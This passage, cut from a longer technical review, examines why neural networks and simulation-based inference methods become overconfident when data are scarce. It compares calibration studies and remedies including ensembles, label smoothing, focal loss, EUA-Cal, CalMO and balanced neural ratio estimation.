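| Predators and prey (Lotka–Volterra) | The predators' parameters | Both populations over time | 19 seconds |
| Merging black holes | Their two masses | Gravitational-wave signal at two detectors | 9 minutes |
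| Stellar stream disturbed by dark matter | Dark matter mass | Density of stars along the stream | 11 hours |

Two of the methods, neural posterior estimation (NPE) and neural ratio estimation (NRE), are amortised, so one trained network handles every observation. The other five start again for each new observation. Three of these are sequential methods, which use neural networks to estimate the posterior, the ratio or the likelihood over several rounds. After each round, they use the current estimate to choose parameters for the next simulations, so they run fewer simulations with parameters that could not have produced the observation. The other two are versions of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), an older approach that needs no neural network. ABC draws parameters, simulates data from them, and keeps the parameters whose simulated data are close to the observation.

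For NPE and NRE, Hermans and colleagues trained five networks at each budget, with 100 passes over the training data, and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new pairs. The other methods don't produce a general-purpose estimator, so they repeated the whole inference for each of 300 observations at each budget. A measured coverage of 95% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points with 300 observations and 0.3 points with 5,000 pairs.

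Testing the five methods that start afresh for each observation takes a lot of computation, because each of the 300 observations needs its own full simulation budget. For the stellar stream, the simulations alone would take about 49 years on one core at the largest budget. The researchers therefore left out both astronomical simulators for these methods. They also left out the epidemic and predator–prey models for sequential likelihood estimation, which had memory problems with such high-dimensional data.

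They chose coverage because the usual benchmarks measure only how far an estimate lies from the exact posterior. In their illustration, a classifier that tries to distinguish samples of the exact posterior from samples of an approximation does equally well whether the approximation is too narrow or too wide. But a region that is too small can exclude the true value, while one that is too large only fails to exclude some false values. Delaunoy, joint first author of the study, relates this to Karl Popper's view that science advances by refuting models, because too little uncertainty can lead scientists to reject a correct model.

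### Every method was overconfident somewhere

Each of the seven methods was overconfident on at least one simulator. Overconfidence tended to be worse at small simulation budgets, especially for the methods that start afresh for each observation. This is a problem for the sequential methods because they are meant to save simulations. They also had an advantage in the comparison because they could use the whole budget on a single observation, while NPE and NRE had to spread it over all possible observations.

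More simulations usually raised the density that a method assigned to the true parameters, although sequential ratio estimation did not improve steadily with the simulation budget on the queue problem. Even a large budget still did not guarantee conservative estimates.

Because the number of passes was fixed, networks with smaller budgets also received fewer weight updates. On most simulators, NPE and NRE updated their weights after every 128 examples, so 100 passes amounted to 800 updates at the smallest budget and 102,400 at the largest. Since longer training tends to raise confidence, this difference probably made the effect of scarce data look smaller than it was.

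Hermans and colleagues inferred at most three parameters at a time, because they computed credible regions on a grid, and the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of parameters. They expect similar or worse overconfidence with more parameters, but they did not test this.

### Why sequential methods and ABC can fail

Hermans and colleagues suggest that a sequential method can reinforce an early mistake. If the estimate after one round is too narrow, it may give the true parameter almost no density. The next round draws its parameters from that estimate, so hardly any simulations use values near the true one. The new training data then contain little that could correct the estimate, and it can become even narrower in later rounds.

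This explanation fits the results at small budgets. The study used ten rounds, so if they were equal in size, a budget of 1,024 simulations left only about 100 for the first estimate, on which all later simulations depended. But the researchers offer the explanation as a possibility and did not test it separately, for example by tracking coverage from round to round.

The overconfidence of ABC is more surprising, because accepting simulations that only loosely match the observation might be expected to make the estimate too wide. The simpler of the two versions kept the closest 1% of simulations, or the closest 100 if that was more. At the smallest budget it therefore kept almost a tenth of all simulations, including some that matched poorly. Hermans and colleagues point out that poor matches can move probability to the wrong place as well. They also had to turn a limited number of accepted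 parameters into a smooth density before computing credible regions, which can introduce further errors.

### Averaging five networks

The researchers also tested ensembles for NPE and NRE by training five networks on the same simulations and averaging their posteriors. The ensembles consistently had higher coverage than their members on average, though some were still overconfident. Coverage probably rose because the networks disagree where data are scarce, and the averaged posterior includes some of this epistemic uncertainty. In a separate test with NRE on the random points, coverage rose with the number of networks.

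Bagging was less reliable. It trains each network on a separate dataset of the same size as the original, drawn from the original with replacement. This should make the networks differ more, but the averaged posterior did not always have higher coverage than single networks. Hermans and colleagues suspect that resampling worsens the data shortage by leaving each network with too few distinct examples. A resampled dataset contains about 63% of the original examples on average, so with a budget of 1,024 simulations, each network trains on only about 650 different ones.

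### Simulators where the budget made little difference

Two later studies in cosmology found no effect of the simulation budget, but for different reasons. Jarugula, Nord and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation*, used NRE to estimate the density of matter and a property of dark energy from images of galaxies whose gravity bends the light of other galaxies behind them. Their estimates were overconfident, and they suspected that a lack of training data was the cause. They trained four networks on about 500,000, 1 million, 1.5 million and 2 million images, but detected no reduction in overconfidence. They could not rule out that ten times as many images would help.

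Scarce data in the usual sense are an unlikely cause here, because even the smallest training set contained about five images for each of the network's roughly 100,000 weights. The way the method combines images may matter more. To estimate the parameters from 100 galaxies, it multiplies 100 estimated ratios, so any small error shared by their logarithms is added 100 times. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers also found overconfident estimates for single galaxies. Their test was also too small to detect a modest improvement. With only 100 pairs of true parameters, a measured coverage of 68% has a standard error of almost five percentage points.

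*Field-level inference under pressure* (2026) found good calibration at every training-set size tested. The researchers trained four inference methods on noisy maps of a faint distortion that hot gas causes in the cosmic microwave background, using training sets that ranged from 3,000 simulations to the full set. Coverage stayed close to the stated level throughout, and every deviation was small enough to be explained by sampling error.

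Noise in the data may be part of the reason. In the earlier example of 83% coverage, the exact posterior had a standard deviation of 0.7, and the error in the network's centre had a standard deviation of 0.71. If noisier data widened the exact posterior to a standard deviation of 2 while the error in the centre stayed the same, a network that gave a standard deviation of 2 would have 95% intervals that cover the truth 93.5% of the time. It would leave out as much epistemic uncertainty as before, but this would reduce coverage much less because the aleatoric uncertainty is larger. Whether 3,000 simulations are too few therefore depends on how precisely the data determine the parameters and how hard the posterior is to learn.

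### Classifiers trained on subsets of their data

In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) trained image classifiers on subsets of ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The smallest subsets had two or three photographs per category. When a subset was small enough for the network to memorise, the log loss on new photographs got much worse as training continued, while the share it misclassified levelled off.

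The researchers interpreted this as growing overconfidence. To check, they divided all the network's scores by a single number, called a temperature, which they chose using held-out examples. This rescaling leaves every prediction unchanged, yet it removed the deterioration in log loss, so the problem must have been mainly the size of the scores.

The study used the same number of weight updates for every subset, so smaller datasets didn't get less training, but the network processed each of their examples more often. With 250,000 updates on 256 photographs each, a network processes every photograph about 50 times when it trains on the full collection, and about 28,000 times when it trains on 2,300 photographs. The results therefore show what happens when a network trains on scarce data for much longer than most people would train it in practice.

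In *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022) trained classifiers to predict whether a column of uneven stiffness would become unstable under compression, and measured their expected calibration error (ECE). On three datasets, they varied the training set from 200 to 10,000 columns. With more data, both the classification error and the ECE fell for ensembles of ten neural networks and for two kinds of model without neural networks.

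Single networks varied more than ensembles. Across training-set sizes, the correlation between error and ECE was 0.61 to 0.85 for single networks and 0.73 to 0.98 for ensembles, depending on the dataset. It was only 0.52 when all models were pooled, so two kinds of model with the same error can differ widely in calibration. This is consistent with Carrell and colleagues' proposal that test error limits ECE without determining it. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues' results support the idea that more data improve calibration, but a lower ECE alone does not show that overconfidence decreased.

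### Less data often means less training

A study of fine-tuning seems to contradict these results. Fine-tuning takes a network already trained on a large general dataset, a stage called pretraining, and trains it further on examples of a particular task. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a language model that reads a message and a question and gives a probability for each possible answer, such as each department that could handle a complaint. They trained it on between 5% and 100% of their 2,818 training examples.

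Accuracy on 1,065 test examples rose from 74.3% to 86.9% as the training set grew, but calibration did not steadily improve. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.7% with 5% of the data, 9.6% with 10%, 4.1% with 20% and 7.0% with all of it. The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with the smallest training set and by 6.6 points with the full one. Chance could produce a difference of about that size with this many test examples, but the results give no evidence that more data reduced overconfidence.

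Each of these runs made four passes over its training set, so the model received only 12 weight updates on the smallest set and 160 on the largest. Khan and Misri therefore trained again on two of the smaller sets until the model had received about 160 updates.

| Training examples | Updates in four passes | ECE after four passes | ECE after about 160 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 12 | 6.7% | 20.6% |
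| 564 | 32 | 5.3% | 13.1% |
| 2,818 | 160 | 7.0% | 7.0% |

When the number of updates was equal, ECE was much higher for smaller training sets. The original comparison did not show this because training on the smallest set had hardly changed the pretrained model. The extra training raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on each of the smaller sets, and either gain could be due to chance. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that later training of image classifiers and language models also adds little accuracy but a lot of calibration error.

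The control has weaknesses. Khan and Misri did not repeat either of the longer runs with a different random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. Their training procedure also holds back a tenth of the training examples to adjust the model's confidence, which left only 14 for the smallest set of 143. Some of the ECE may therefore come from a poor adjustment, although the short run on the same set also used 14 examples for the adjustment and had a much lower ECE.

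Neither comparison changes the dataset size alone. With a fixed number of passes, a model trained on less data gets fewer updates, and with a fixed number of updates, it sees each example more often. Someone who fine-tunes on 143 examples and stops after four passes will not necessarily end up with a badly overconfident model, but someone who keeps training in the hope of better accuracy probably will. Hermans and colleagues saw the effect of scarce data even with a fixed number of passes, perhaps because their networks were not pretrained and received at least several hundred updates.

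### Scarce pretraining data and scarce fine-tuning data

A network can have plenty of pretraining data but few fine-tuning examples, or the reverse. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared image classifiers pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million photographs and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. More pretraining data made the classifiers more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. For one network, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. For a larger one, it was 2.7%, 3.1% and 2.4%.

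In these comparisons, the networks with more pretraining data had also trained for longer, so a further experiment varied the two separately. The number of pretraining examples still had no significant effect on calibration. Longer pretraining made the networks more accurate but worse calibrated, much as longer training did in the fine-tuning studies.

This is weak evidence against an effect of scarce data. All the networks were fine-tuned on more than a million labelled photographs, so none was short of examples of the task itself. Temperature scaling also removes any general overconfidence, which is what scarce data should produce. The similar ECEs after scaling show that pretraining data did not affect the remaining calibration errors. Minderer and colleagues' result leaves open whether more pretraining would protect a network with only a few hundred fine-tuning examples from overconfidence.

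*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that several newer image classifiers were less confident on ImageNet than their accuracy warranted. ConvNeXt, one of these networks, classified 86.2% of photographs correctly and had an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for the older Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6%, so most of its calibration error came from a general lack of confidence.

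The finding shows that large networks are not always overconfident, but it comes from a setting where data were plentiful. ConvNeXt was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet before being fine-tuned on the standard one. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining, altered copies of the training images and regularisation (restrictions that discourage overfitting) as possible causes of the low confidence, but they did not separate their effects.

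They also fine-tuned networks on four sets of medical images, ranging from 780 to 109,309 images. The ImageNet results did not carry over to these sets, where ConvNeXt and ResNet, an older network of the same general type, were consistently more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. When the researchers artificially degraded skin images, ECE rose along with the error for every network, including the kinds whose ECE had fallen on degraded ImageNet photographs. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training on vast amounts of similar data, not from the networks' design. These results don't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the four medical sets also differ in the type of image and the number of categories.

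### How noise distorts the calibration error

Measuring a trend in ECE is difficult because chance alone makes ECE positive. Even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, the share of correct predictions in each bin differs a little from the average confidence. ECE adds up the absolute differences, so they do not cancel. If $N$ test predictions fall evenly into $M$ bins and the classifier is right with probability close to $p$ in each, the expected ECE from chance alone is about

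$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{M\,p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

Even a perfectly calibrated model usually has a measured expected calibration error (ECE) above zero, because each bin contains a limited number of predictions. With 1,000 test predictions split evenly into ten bins, its measured ECE averages about 3.2% at an accuracy of 80% and 1.7% at an accuracy of 95%. Scarce training data lower accuracy, so they can raise the measured ECE even if calibration has not changed. Binning can also make the measured ECE too low, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel.

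Minderer and colleagues found that these errors can reverse a conclusion. Within one family of networks, ECE after temperature scaling either rose or fell as classification error increased, depending on the number of bins. Their main results used 40,000 test photographs and 100 bins. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated classifier with 80% accuracy could have a measured ECE of up to 1.6% in such a test. The three nearly identical values around 1.85% may therefore be mostly noise, which would hide small differences between the networks.

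Differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. Khan and Misri trained twice on 20% of their examples, with different random seeds, and got ECEs of 5.3% and 3.0%. Four runs on the full dataset gave values between 6.6% and 7.3%. Most of the sizes in between had only one run, so the rises and falls in ECE between them may mean little. The rise to 20.6% in the longer run is too large for test noise to explain, but its exact size is uncertain without repeated runs.

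Khan and Misri also replaced about 10% of the labels in the full training set with wrong ones and retrained the model. The ECE was 6.4%, close to the 7.0% for correct labels, but the model's average confidence was 4.6 points below its accuracy instead of 6.6 points above.

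## Losses that limit a classifier's confidence

Label smoothing and focal loss are alternatives to log loss that limit how much training raises a network's scores on examples it already classifies correctly. Researchers introduced both for reasons other than reducing overconfidence. Label smoothing was meant to improve accuracy, and focal loss was meant to help detect objects when some categories are much rarer than others.

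### What happens to an example that is already correct

Let $p$ be the probability the network gives to the correct category of a training example. Under log loss, each training step pushes that category's score up in proportion to $1 - p$. The push weakens as $p$ approaches 1 but never reaches zero.

Label smoothing changes the target. As Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, describe it, the target for the correct category falls from 1 to $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$, where $K$ is the number of categories and $\alpha$ the strength of the smoothing. Every other category gets a target of $\alpha/K$ instead of 0. The push on the correct category's score is then

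$$\left(1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{K}\right) - p,$$

which is negative once $p$ exceeds the target.

Focal loss keeps the target at 1 but gives less weight to examples that the network already fits well:

$$-(1-p)^\gamma \log p.$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes the reduction stronger, and $\gamma = 0$ gives back the log loss. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, show that the push equals that of log loss multiplied by

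$$g(p, \gamma) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p.$$

The table gives the push on the correct category's score under each loss.

| Probability of correct category | Log loss | Label smoothing (10 categories, α = 0.1) | Focal loss (γ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.00000004 |

Label smoothing lowers the score of an example that the network fits too confidently. Focal loss never lowers the score, but it almost stops raising it. Suppose there are two categories and each training step changes the score by the size of the loss's gradient with respect to that score. Raising the predicted probability of the correct category from 50% to 99% then takes about 100 steps under log loss and about 6 million under focal loss with $\gamma = 3$.

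Too large a $\gamma$ stops training early. From about $\gamma = 7$, the push toward higher confidence nearly vanishes when the network is only 50% sure of the correct category. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore used $\gamma = 5$ for examples with $p$ below 20% and $\gamma = 3$ for the rest. Compared with log loss, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) in 10 of 11 combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, one network's ECE fell from 17.5% to 4.5%. In the exception, a network that classified the sentiment of sentences, ECE rose from 7.4% to 9.2%. The best rescaling for this network raised its confidence, so focal loss had made it too cautious.

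### A ceiling that ignores the amount of data

With 10 categories and a label smoothing strength of 0.1, the target probability for the correct category is 1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91. This output minimizes the loss on a training example whether the dataset has 100 examples or a million, because the formula does not depend on the number of examples.

Suppose for simplicity that a network is also 91% confident in its predictions on new inputs. If it was trained on 100 examples and is right 60% of the time, it is still badly overconfident. If it was trained on a million and is right 99.9% of the time, it is underconfident by about nine percentage points, and more data will not correct this. More generally, if a category's true frequency for some input is $\eta$, the best output under label smoothing is $(1-\alpha)\eta + \alpha/K$, even with unlimited data. In this example, a true frequency of 70%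 becomes 64%.

Real networks are less uniform than this. Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing tightly clusters a network's internal representations of training images from the same category, but the representations of new images spread out, which gives a range of confidences. With a well-chosen smoothing strength for each dataset, label smoothing reduced ECE from 15.0% to 2.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 7.1% to 3.5% on ImageNet.

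The right strength depends on how accurate the network will be. In the simplified case, the ceiling matches an accuracy of 80% at $\alpha \approx 0.22$ and an accuracy of 95% at $\alpha \approx 0.06$. Scarce data lower accuracy, so they require more smoothing. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) observed this in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, where they trained networks on between 3,000 and 40,000 images from CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories. For both label smoothing and focal loss, the strength that gave the lowest ECE decreased as the training set grew.

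Either loss can therefore make a classifier more cautious when data are scarce, but only if its strength is tuned on held-out examples, which are also scarce. Wang and colleagues found that a small change in strength could raise ECE considerably. In their main comparison, they chose the strengths by ECE on the test data itself, so the results for both losses look somewhat better than they should.

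### Why focal loss can work despite a biased optimum

Log loss has its minimum at the true probabilities when data are unlimited. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that focal loss does not. At its minimum, the outputs $p_k$ and the true probabilities $\eta_k$ satisfy

$$\eta_k = \frac{p_k / g(p_k, \gamma)}{\sum_j p_j / g(p_j, \gamma)},$$

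with the same function $g$ as above. For two categories and $\gamma = 3$, an output of 70% corresponds to a true probability of about 96%. The category with the highest output is still the right one to predict, but whenever that output lies strictly between 50% and 100%, it is too low. With many categories, the highest output can also be too high when it is well below 50%.

With unlimited data, minimising focal loss makes a classifier underconfident. But if a small training set contains each input only once, with a single label, focal loss is lowest when the network gives each of those labels a probability of 1, as with log loss. The minimum therefore doesn't limit the confidence of a network that can memorise its examples. Focal loss helps with scarce data because training approaches this minimum so slowly.

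Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that the underconfidence caused by focal loss can cancel the overconfidence caused by fitting a finite sample. Their experiments support this. Of the four values of $\gamma$ they tried, the best for a 110-layer network was $\gamma = 2$ when trained on all of CIFAR-10 and $\gamma = 3$ when trained on a tenth of it. For an eight-layer network trained on the whole dataset, the best was $\gamma = 0$, which is ordinary log loss.

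They also used the formula to convert the networks' outputs into estimates of the true probabilities. This worked well on a large dataset of house-number photographs but made calibration worse on CIFAR-10, and it became less effective as the dataset shrank. The conversion removes the underconfidence due to focal loss but not the overconfidence due to overfitting. On 30 other datasets, focal loss without the conversion was usually worse than log loss.

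### Staying close to an earlier version of the network

Label smoothing pulls every training example towards the same target, however ambiguous the example is. EUA-Cal, which Xie and colleagues propose in their 2026 study of later training, gives each example its own target. They first train a network with log loss and keep a copy from the early stage when its calibration on held-out examples is best. For image classifiers, that stage usually came after 60 of 200 passes through the data, or 40 of 100. For language models, the copy was the pretrained model itself or a version from 5 to 15 fine-tuning steps later.

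The main training then minimises

$$\text{log loss} + a\,\text{KL}\bigl(p^{\text{early}}\,\|\,p\bigr) + b\,\text{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p\bigr).$$

Here $p$ is the current prediction and $p^{\text{early}}$ is the early copy's prediction for the same example. The distribution $q$ comes from the early copy's internal representations. For each category, the method averages the representations of that category's training examples, giving more weight to those the early copy classified confidently and correctly. $q$ is confident for an example close to one category's average and uncertain for an example between several averages. Xie and colleagues recommend setting $a$ and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3.

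Adding up the gradients shows that this is equivalent to training with log loss on a softened label,

$$\frac{y + a\,p^{\text{early}} + b\,q}{1 + a + b},$$

where $y$ is the original label. Take $a = b = 0.2$. If the early copy and $q$ both give the correct category 60%, the target is 89%. If both give it 98%, the target is 99%. An easy example can therefore keep a high confidence while an ambiguous one cannot.

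The table compares the resulting ECE with that of other losses. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are sets of multiple-choice school science questions, and the language model is Llama3-8B.

| Model and data | Training examples | Log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss | EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 3.4% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Image classifier, CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | 9.2% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
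| Language model, ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 6.5% | 3.8% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Language model, ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 17.2% | 15.2% | 13.0% | 3.6% |

Accuracy hardly changed; on ARC-Challenge it was 80.9%, compared with 81.3% under log loss. The choice of copy mattered more. A later, slightly more accurate copy had an ECE of 9.7% on ARC-Challenge.

Xie and colleagues did not vary the size of the training set. The result with ARC-Challenge's 1,119 training questions is encouraging, but those questions are also harder than the ones in the other sets, so the table cannot show how the benefit depends on the amount of data. The method may adapt to smaller training sets. If an early copy trained on fewer examples is less confident about them, the targets become softer without any change to $a$ or $b$. But choosing that copy requires held-out examples, of which ARC-Challenge provides 299.

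### Making confidence hold near the training examples

The networks that Morosini and colleagues trained with Muon were well calibrated on the training set but not on the test set. They attribute this to the correct category's margin, which can be large at a training image but collapse when the image changes slightly. New images resemble the training images without matching any of them, so a margin that exists only at the training images is of little use.

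They designed a loss, CalMO, to prevent this. For each training image $x$, it searches for a slightly altered copy $x'$ on which the network does as badly as possible, with no pixel changing by more than about 3% of its range. It then minimises

$$\text{log loss} + \lambda_r\,\text{KL}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\bigr) + \lambda_s\,\bigl\|\nabla_x m(x,y)\bigr\|^2.$$

The second term penalises differences between the predictions for the image and its altered copy. The third penalises a margin $m$ that changes quickly as the image changes. Unlike label smoothing, CalMO allows a network to be arbitrarily confident about a training image, provided that it is nearly as confident about slightly different images.

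The researchers trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with each of four training algorithms, using 10,000 weight updates and the same settings for both losses.

| Training algorithm | Test ECE, log loss | Test ECE, CalMO | Accuracy, log loss | Accuracy, CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 8.1% | 5.6% | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| AdamW | 6.1% | 4.5% | 80.7% | 83.2% |
| Muon | 6.5% | 1.9% | 80.3% | 81.7% |
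| SAM | 2.0% | 1.7% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

The improvement was largest for Muon, as the paper's explanation predicts. For SAM, which already favours weights that can change without changing the loss much, the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. The two penalties clearly worked better together than separately only with Muon. Using one penalty gave a slightly lower ECE than using both with SGD (5.3%, penalising changes in margins) and AdamW (3.9%, penalising changes in predictions).

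The lower ECE may partly reflect higher accuracy, which rose by almost five points with SGD. Searching for altered images also adds computation to each update, although training longer with log loss did not close the gap. Like Xie and colleagues, Morosini and colleagues did not test their loss on small training sets. The idea should suit scarce data, where new inputs tend to lie further from the nearest training example, but that greater distance may also make a 3% change in the pixels too small to matter.

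### Does limiting confidence make later correction harder?

Wang and colleagues tested whether a network trained with a cautious loss is still better calibrated than an ordinary one after temperature scaling corrects both networks' scores. They trained image classifiers on three datasets and a text classifier on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages sorted by topic, and repeated every run five times. The table gives ECE before and after temperature scaling.

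| Dataset | Log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3.0% → 0.7% | 1.8% → 1.4% | 1.0% → 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4% → 1.0% | 2.7% → 2.5% | 3.0% → 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.5% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 2.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.8% → 3.1% | 5.9% → 5.2% | 3.8% → 3.8% |

Log loss was the worst of the three on every dataset before the correction. Afterwards it was the best or level with the best, though some of the differences are within the variation between runs.

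Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to lost information. They recorded the point in training after which the network always classified a given training image correctly, and treated images learned late as hard. Under log loss, the images' highest scores varied widely and partly separated easy images from hard ones. Label smoothing compressed these scores into a narrow range, which made easy and hard images difficult to tell apart. The smoothed networks' average confidence was about right, but they were still overconfident on the inputs they were least sure of, so they must have been underconfident on others. No single temperature can correct both errors, because it moves every confidence in the same direction.

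Müller and colleagues had already found a sign of this loss of information when they trained small networks to imitate the output probabilities of larger ones. On handwritten digits, a large network trained with label smoothing misclassified 0.59% of test images, compared with 0.67% for one trained without it. But the small network that imitated the smoothed one misclassified 0.91%, compared with 0.74% for the small network that imitated the other. The smoothed probabilities contained less information about which digits resemble each other.

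Other experiments have also found no clear calibration advantage for label smoothing over log loss after temperature scaling. In Mukhoti and colleagues' comparison, label smoothing gave a higher ECE after scaling in all 11 combinations of network and dataset. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) found log loss similar or better after scaling on CIFAR-10. Minderer and colleagues recommend training without label smoothing and rescaling afterwards because, they argue, smoothing makes networks artificially underconfident.

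The case against focal loss is much weaker. Mukhoti and colleagues found it better than log loss after temperature scaling in all 11 combinations, at about the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues chose the $\gamma$ that gave the lowest ECE before scaling, which was $\gamma = 5$ on two datasets. On 20 Newsgroups, this reduced accuracy from 73% to 59%. A milder focal loss might have done better. In a later experiment by Wang and colleagues, $\gamma = 1$ gave the lowest ECE after scaling on that dataset, which they note has the fewest training examples of the four. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the best results came from a loss they designed to do the opposite of focal loss, giving more weight to examples that the network already fits well. Some restraint during training may therefore help when data are scarce, even if a correction follows, but a single small dataset is weak evidence for that.

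The objection also depends on the correction working. Wang and colleagues varied the number of held-out examples, and log loss kept its advantage with as few as 1,000 images or 200 messages, but many small projects can't spare that many. A temperature chosen on familiar inputs can also be wrong for unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how often each was less certain about a randomly chosen photograph of a house number, which fits none of the ten categories, than about a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image. For one network this was 62% of the time with log loss, 60% after temperature scaling and 91% with focal loss. For another, all three figures were between 96% and 99%.

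The main comparisons for EUA-Cal and CalMO do not include temperature scaling, so it is unclear whether either method would keep its advantage over an ordinary network rescaled in this way. This concern may apply less to EUA-Cal than to label smoothing, because EUA-Cal's targets preserve differences between easy and ambiguous examples.

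## Penalties that favour wider posteriors

Label smoothing and focal loss give biased probabilities even with unlimited data. In simulation-based inference, researchers wanted a loss that widens the posterior when simulations are scarce but still gives the exact posterior when they are plentiful. One approach keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty that is zero for the exact posterior. Balancing penalises a classifier whose average output is too high or too low, and a later method penalises incorrect coverage directly.

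### The balancing condition

Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, introduced balancing for neural ratio estimation (NRE). The NRE classifier outputs $\hat d(\theta, x)$, the probability that a pair is genuine and not a shuffled one, in which $\theta$ has nothing to do with $x$. The classifier is balanced if its average outputs on the two kinds of pair add up to 1:

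$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta,x)}\bigl[\hat d(\theta,x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)p(x)}\bigl[\hat d(\theta,x)\bigr] = 1.$$

Since half of the pairs are genuine, this means the average output over all pairs is one half. A classifier that averages 0.8 on genuine pairs and 0.2 on shuffled ones is balanced. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for every pair is also balanced, and its posterior equals the prior.

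The ideal classifier, $d = p(\theta,x)/[p(\theta,x) + p(\theta)p(x)]$, always meets the condition. Writing the two averages as a single integral makes the denominator cancel:

$$\iint \bigl[p(\theta,x) + p(\theta)p(x)\bigr]\,d(\theta,x)\,d\theta\,dx = \iint p(\theta,x)\,d\theta\,dx = 1.$$

Restricting training to balanced classifiers therefore does not exclude the exact posterior.

### What balance implies about confidence

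If $\hat d$ is balanced, then $[p(\theta,x) + p(\theta)p(x)]\,\hat d(\theta,x)$ integrates to 1 and is never negative, so it is a probability density. The KL divergence between $p(\theta,x)$ and this density cannot be negative, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta,x)}\left[\log\frac{p(\theta,x)}{[p(\theta,x)+p(\theta)p(x)]\,\hat d(\theta,x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta,x)}\left[\log\frac{d(\theta,x)}{\hat d(\theta,x)}\right] \ge 0.$$

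The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta,x)}\left[\frac{d(\theta,x)}{\hat d(\theta,x)}\right] \ge 1.$$

This is Theorem 1 of the paper. A second theorem uses the same reasoning to show that, for shuffled pairs, the average of $(1-d)/(1-\hat d)$ is also at least 1. Delaunoy and colleagues interpret the two results to mean that a balanced classifier tends towards caution, giving genuine pairs too low a probability of being genuine and shuffled pairs too low a probability of being shuffled.

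The inequality with the logarithm means that a balanced classifier's expected log loss on genuine pairs is at least as high as the ideal classifier's. An unbalanced classifier can get a lower loss on these pairs by raising all its outputs, but this increases its loss on shuffled pairs.

The step from here to wider posteriors is informal. An output that is too low makes the ratio, and therefore the posterior density at that parameter value, too low. If outputs were too low wherever the exact posterior is higher than the prior, and too high wherever it is lower, the estimated posterior would lie between the prior and the exact posterior. But the theorems concern averages over all pairs, so they do not guarantee this for any particular observation.

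### A balanced classifier can be overconfident

A classifier that labels 80% of genuine pairs and 80% of shuffled pairs correctly, always with 99% confidence, has an average output of 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794 on genuine pairs and 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206 on shuffled ones. These averages sum to exactly 1, so the classifier is balanced, but it is wrong 20 times as often as its confidence implies.

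Theorem 1 holds for this classifier too. Suppose it outputs 0.99 and 0.01 where the ideal outputs are 0.8 and 0.2. For 80% of genuine pairs, $d/\hat d$ is 0.8/0.99, or about 0.81. For the other 20%, it is 0.2/0.01, or 20. The average is about 4.6, far above 1, even though the classifier is too confident about every pair. The classifier's output implies that an observation makes a parameter value 99 times as probable as before when the true factor is 4.

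The average is high because the few confident mistakes have such large ratios, and more confidence would raise it further. Balance only rules out an overall bias towards one of the two answers. A classifier that is right equally often on both kinds of pair and assigns the same confidence to every answer is balanced, whatever that confidence is.

A classifier that memorises its training data, outputting 1 for every genuine pair and 0 for every shuffled one, is balanced on those data however badly it does on new pairs. The theorems therefore do not show that balancing prevents overconfidence, and the case for it depends on experiments.

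### The penalised loss

To encourage balance, Delaunoy and colleagues add a penalty to the classifier's log loss:

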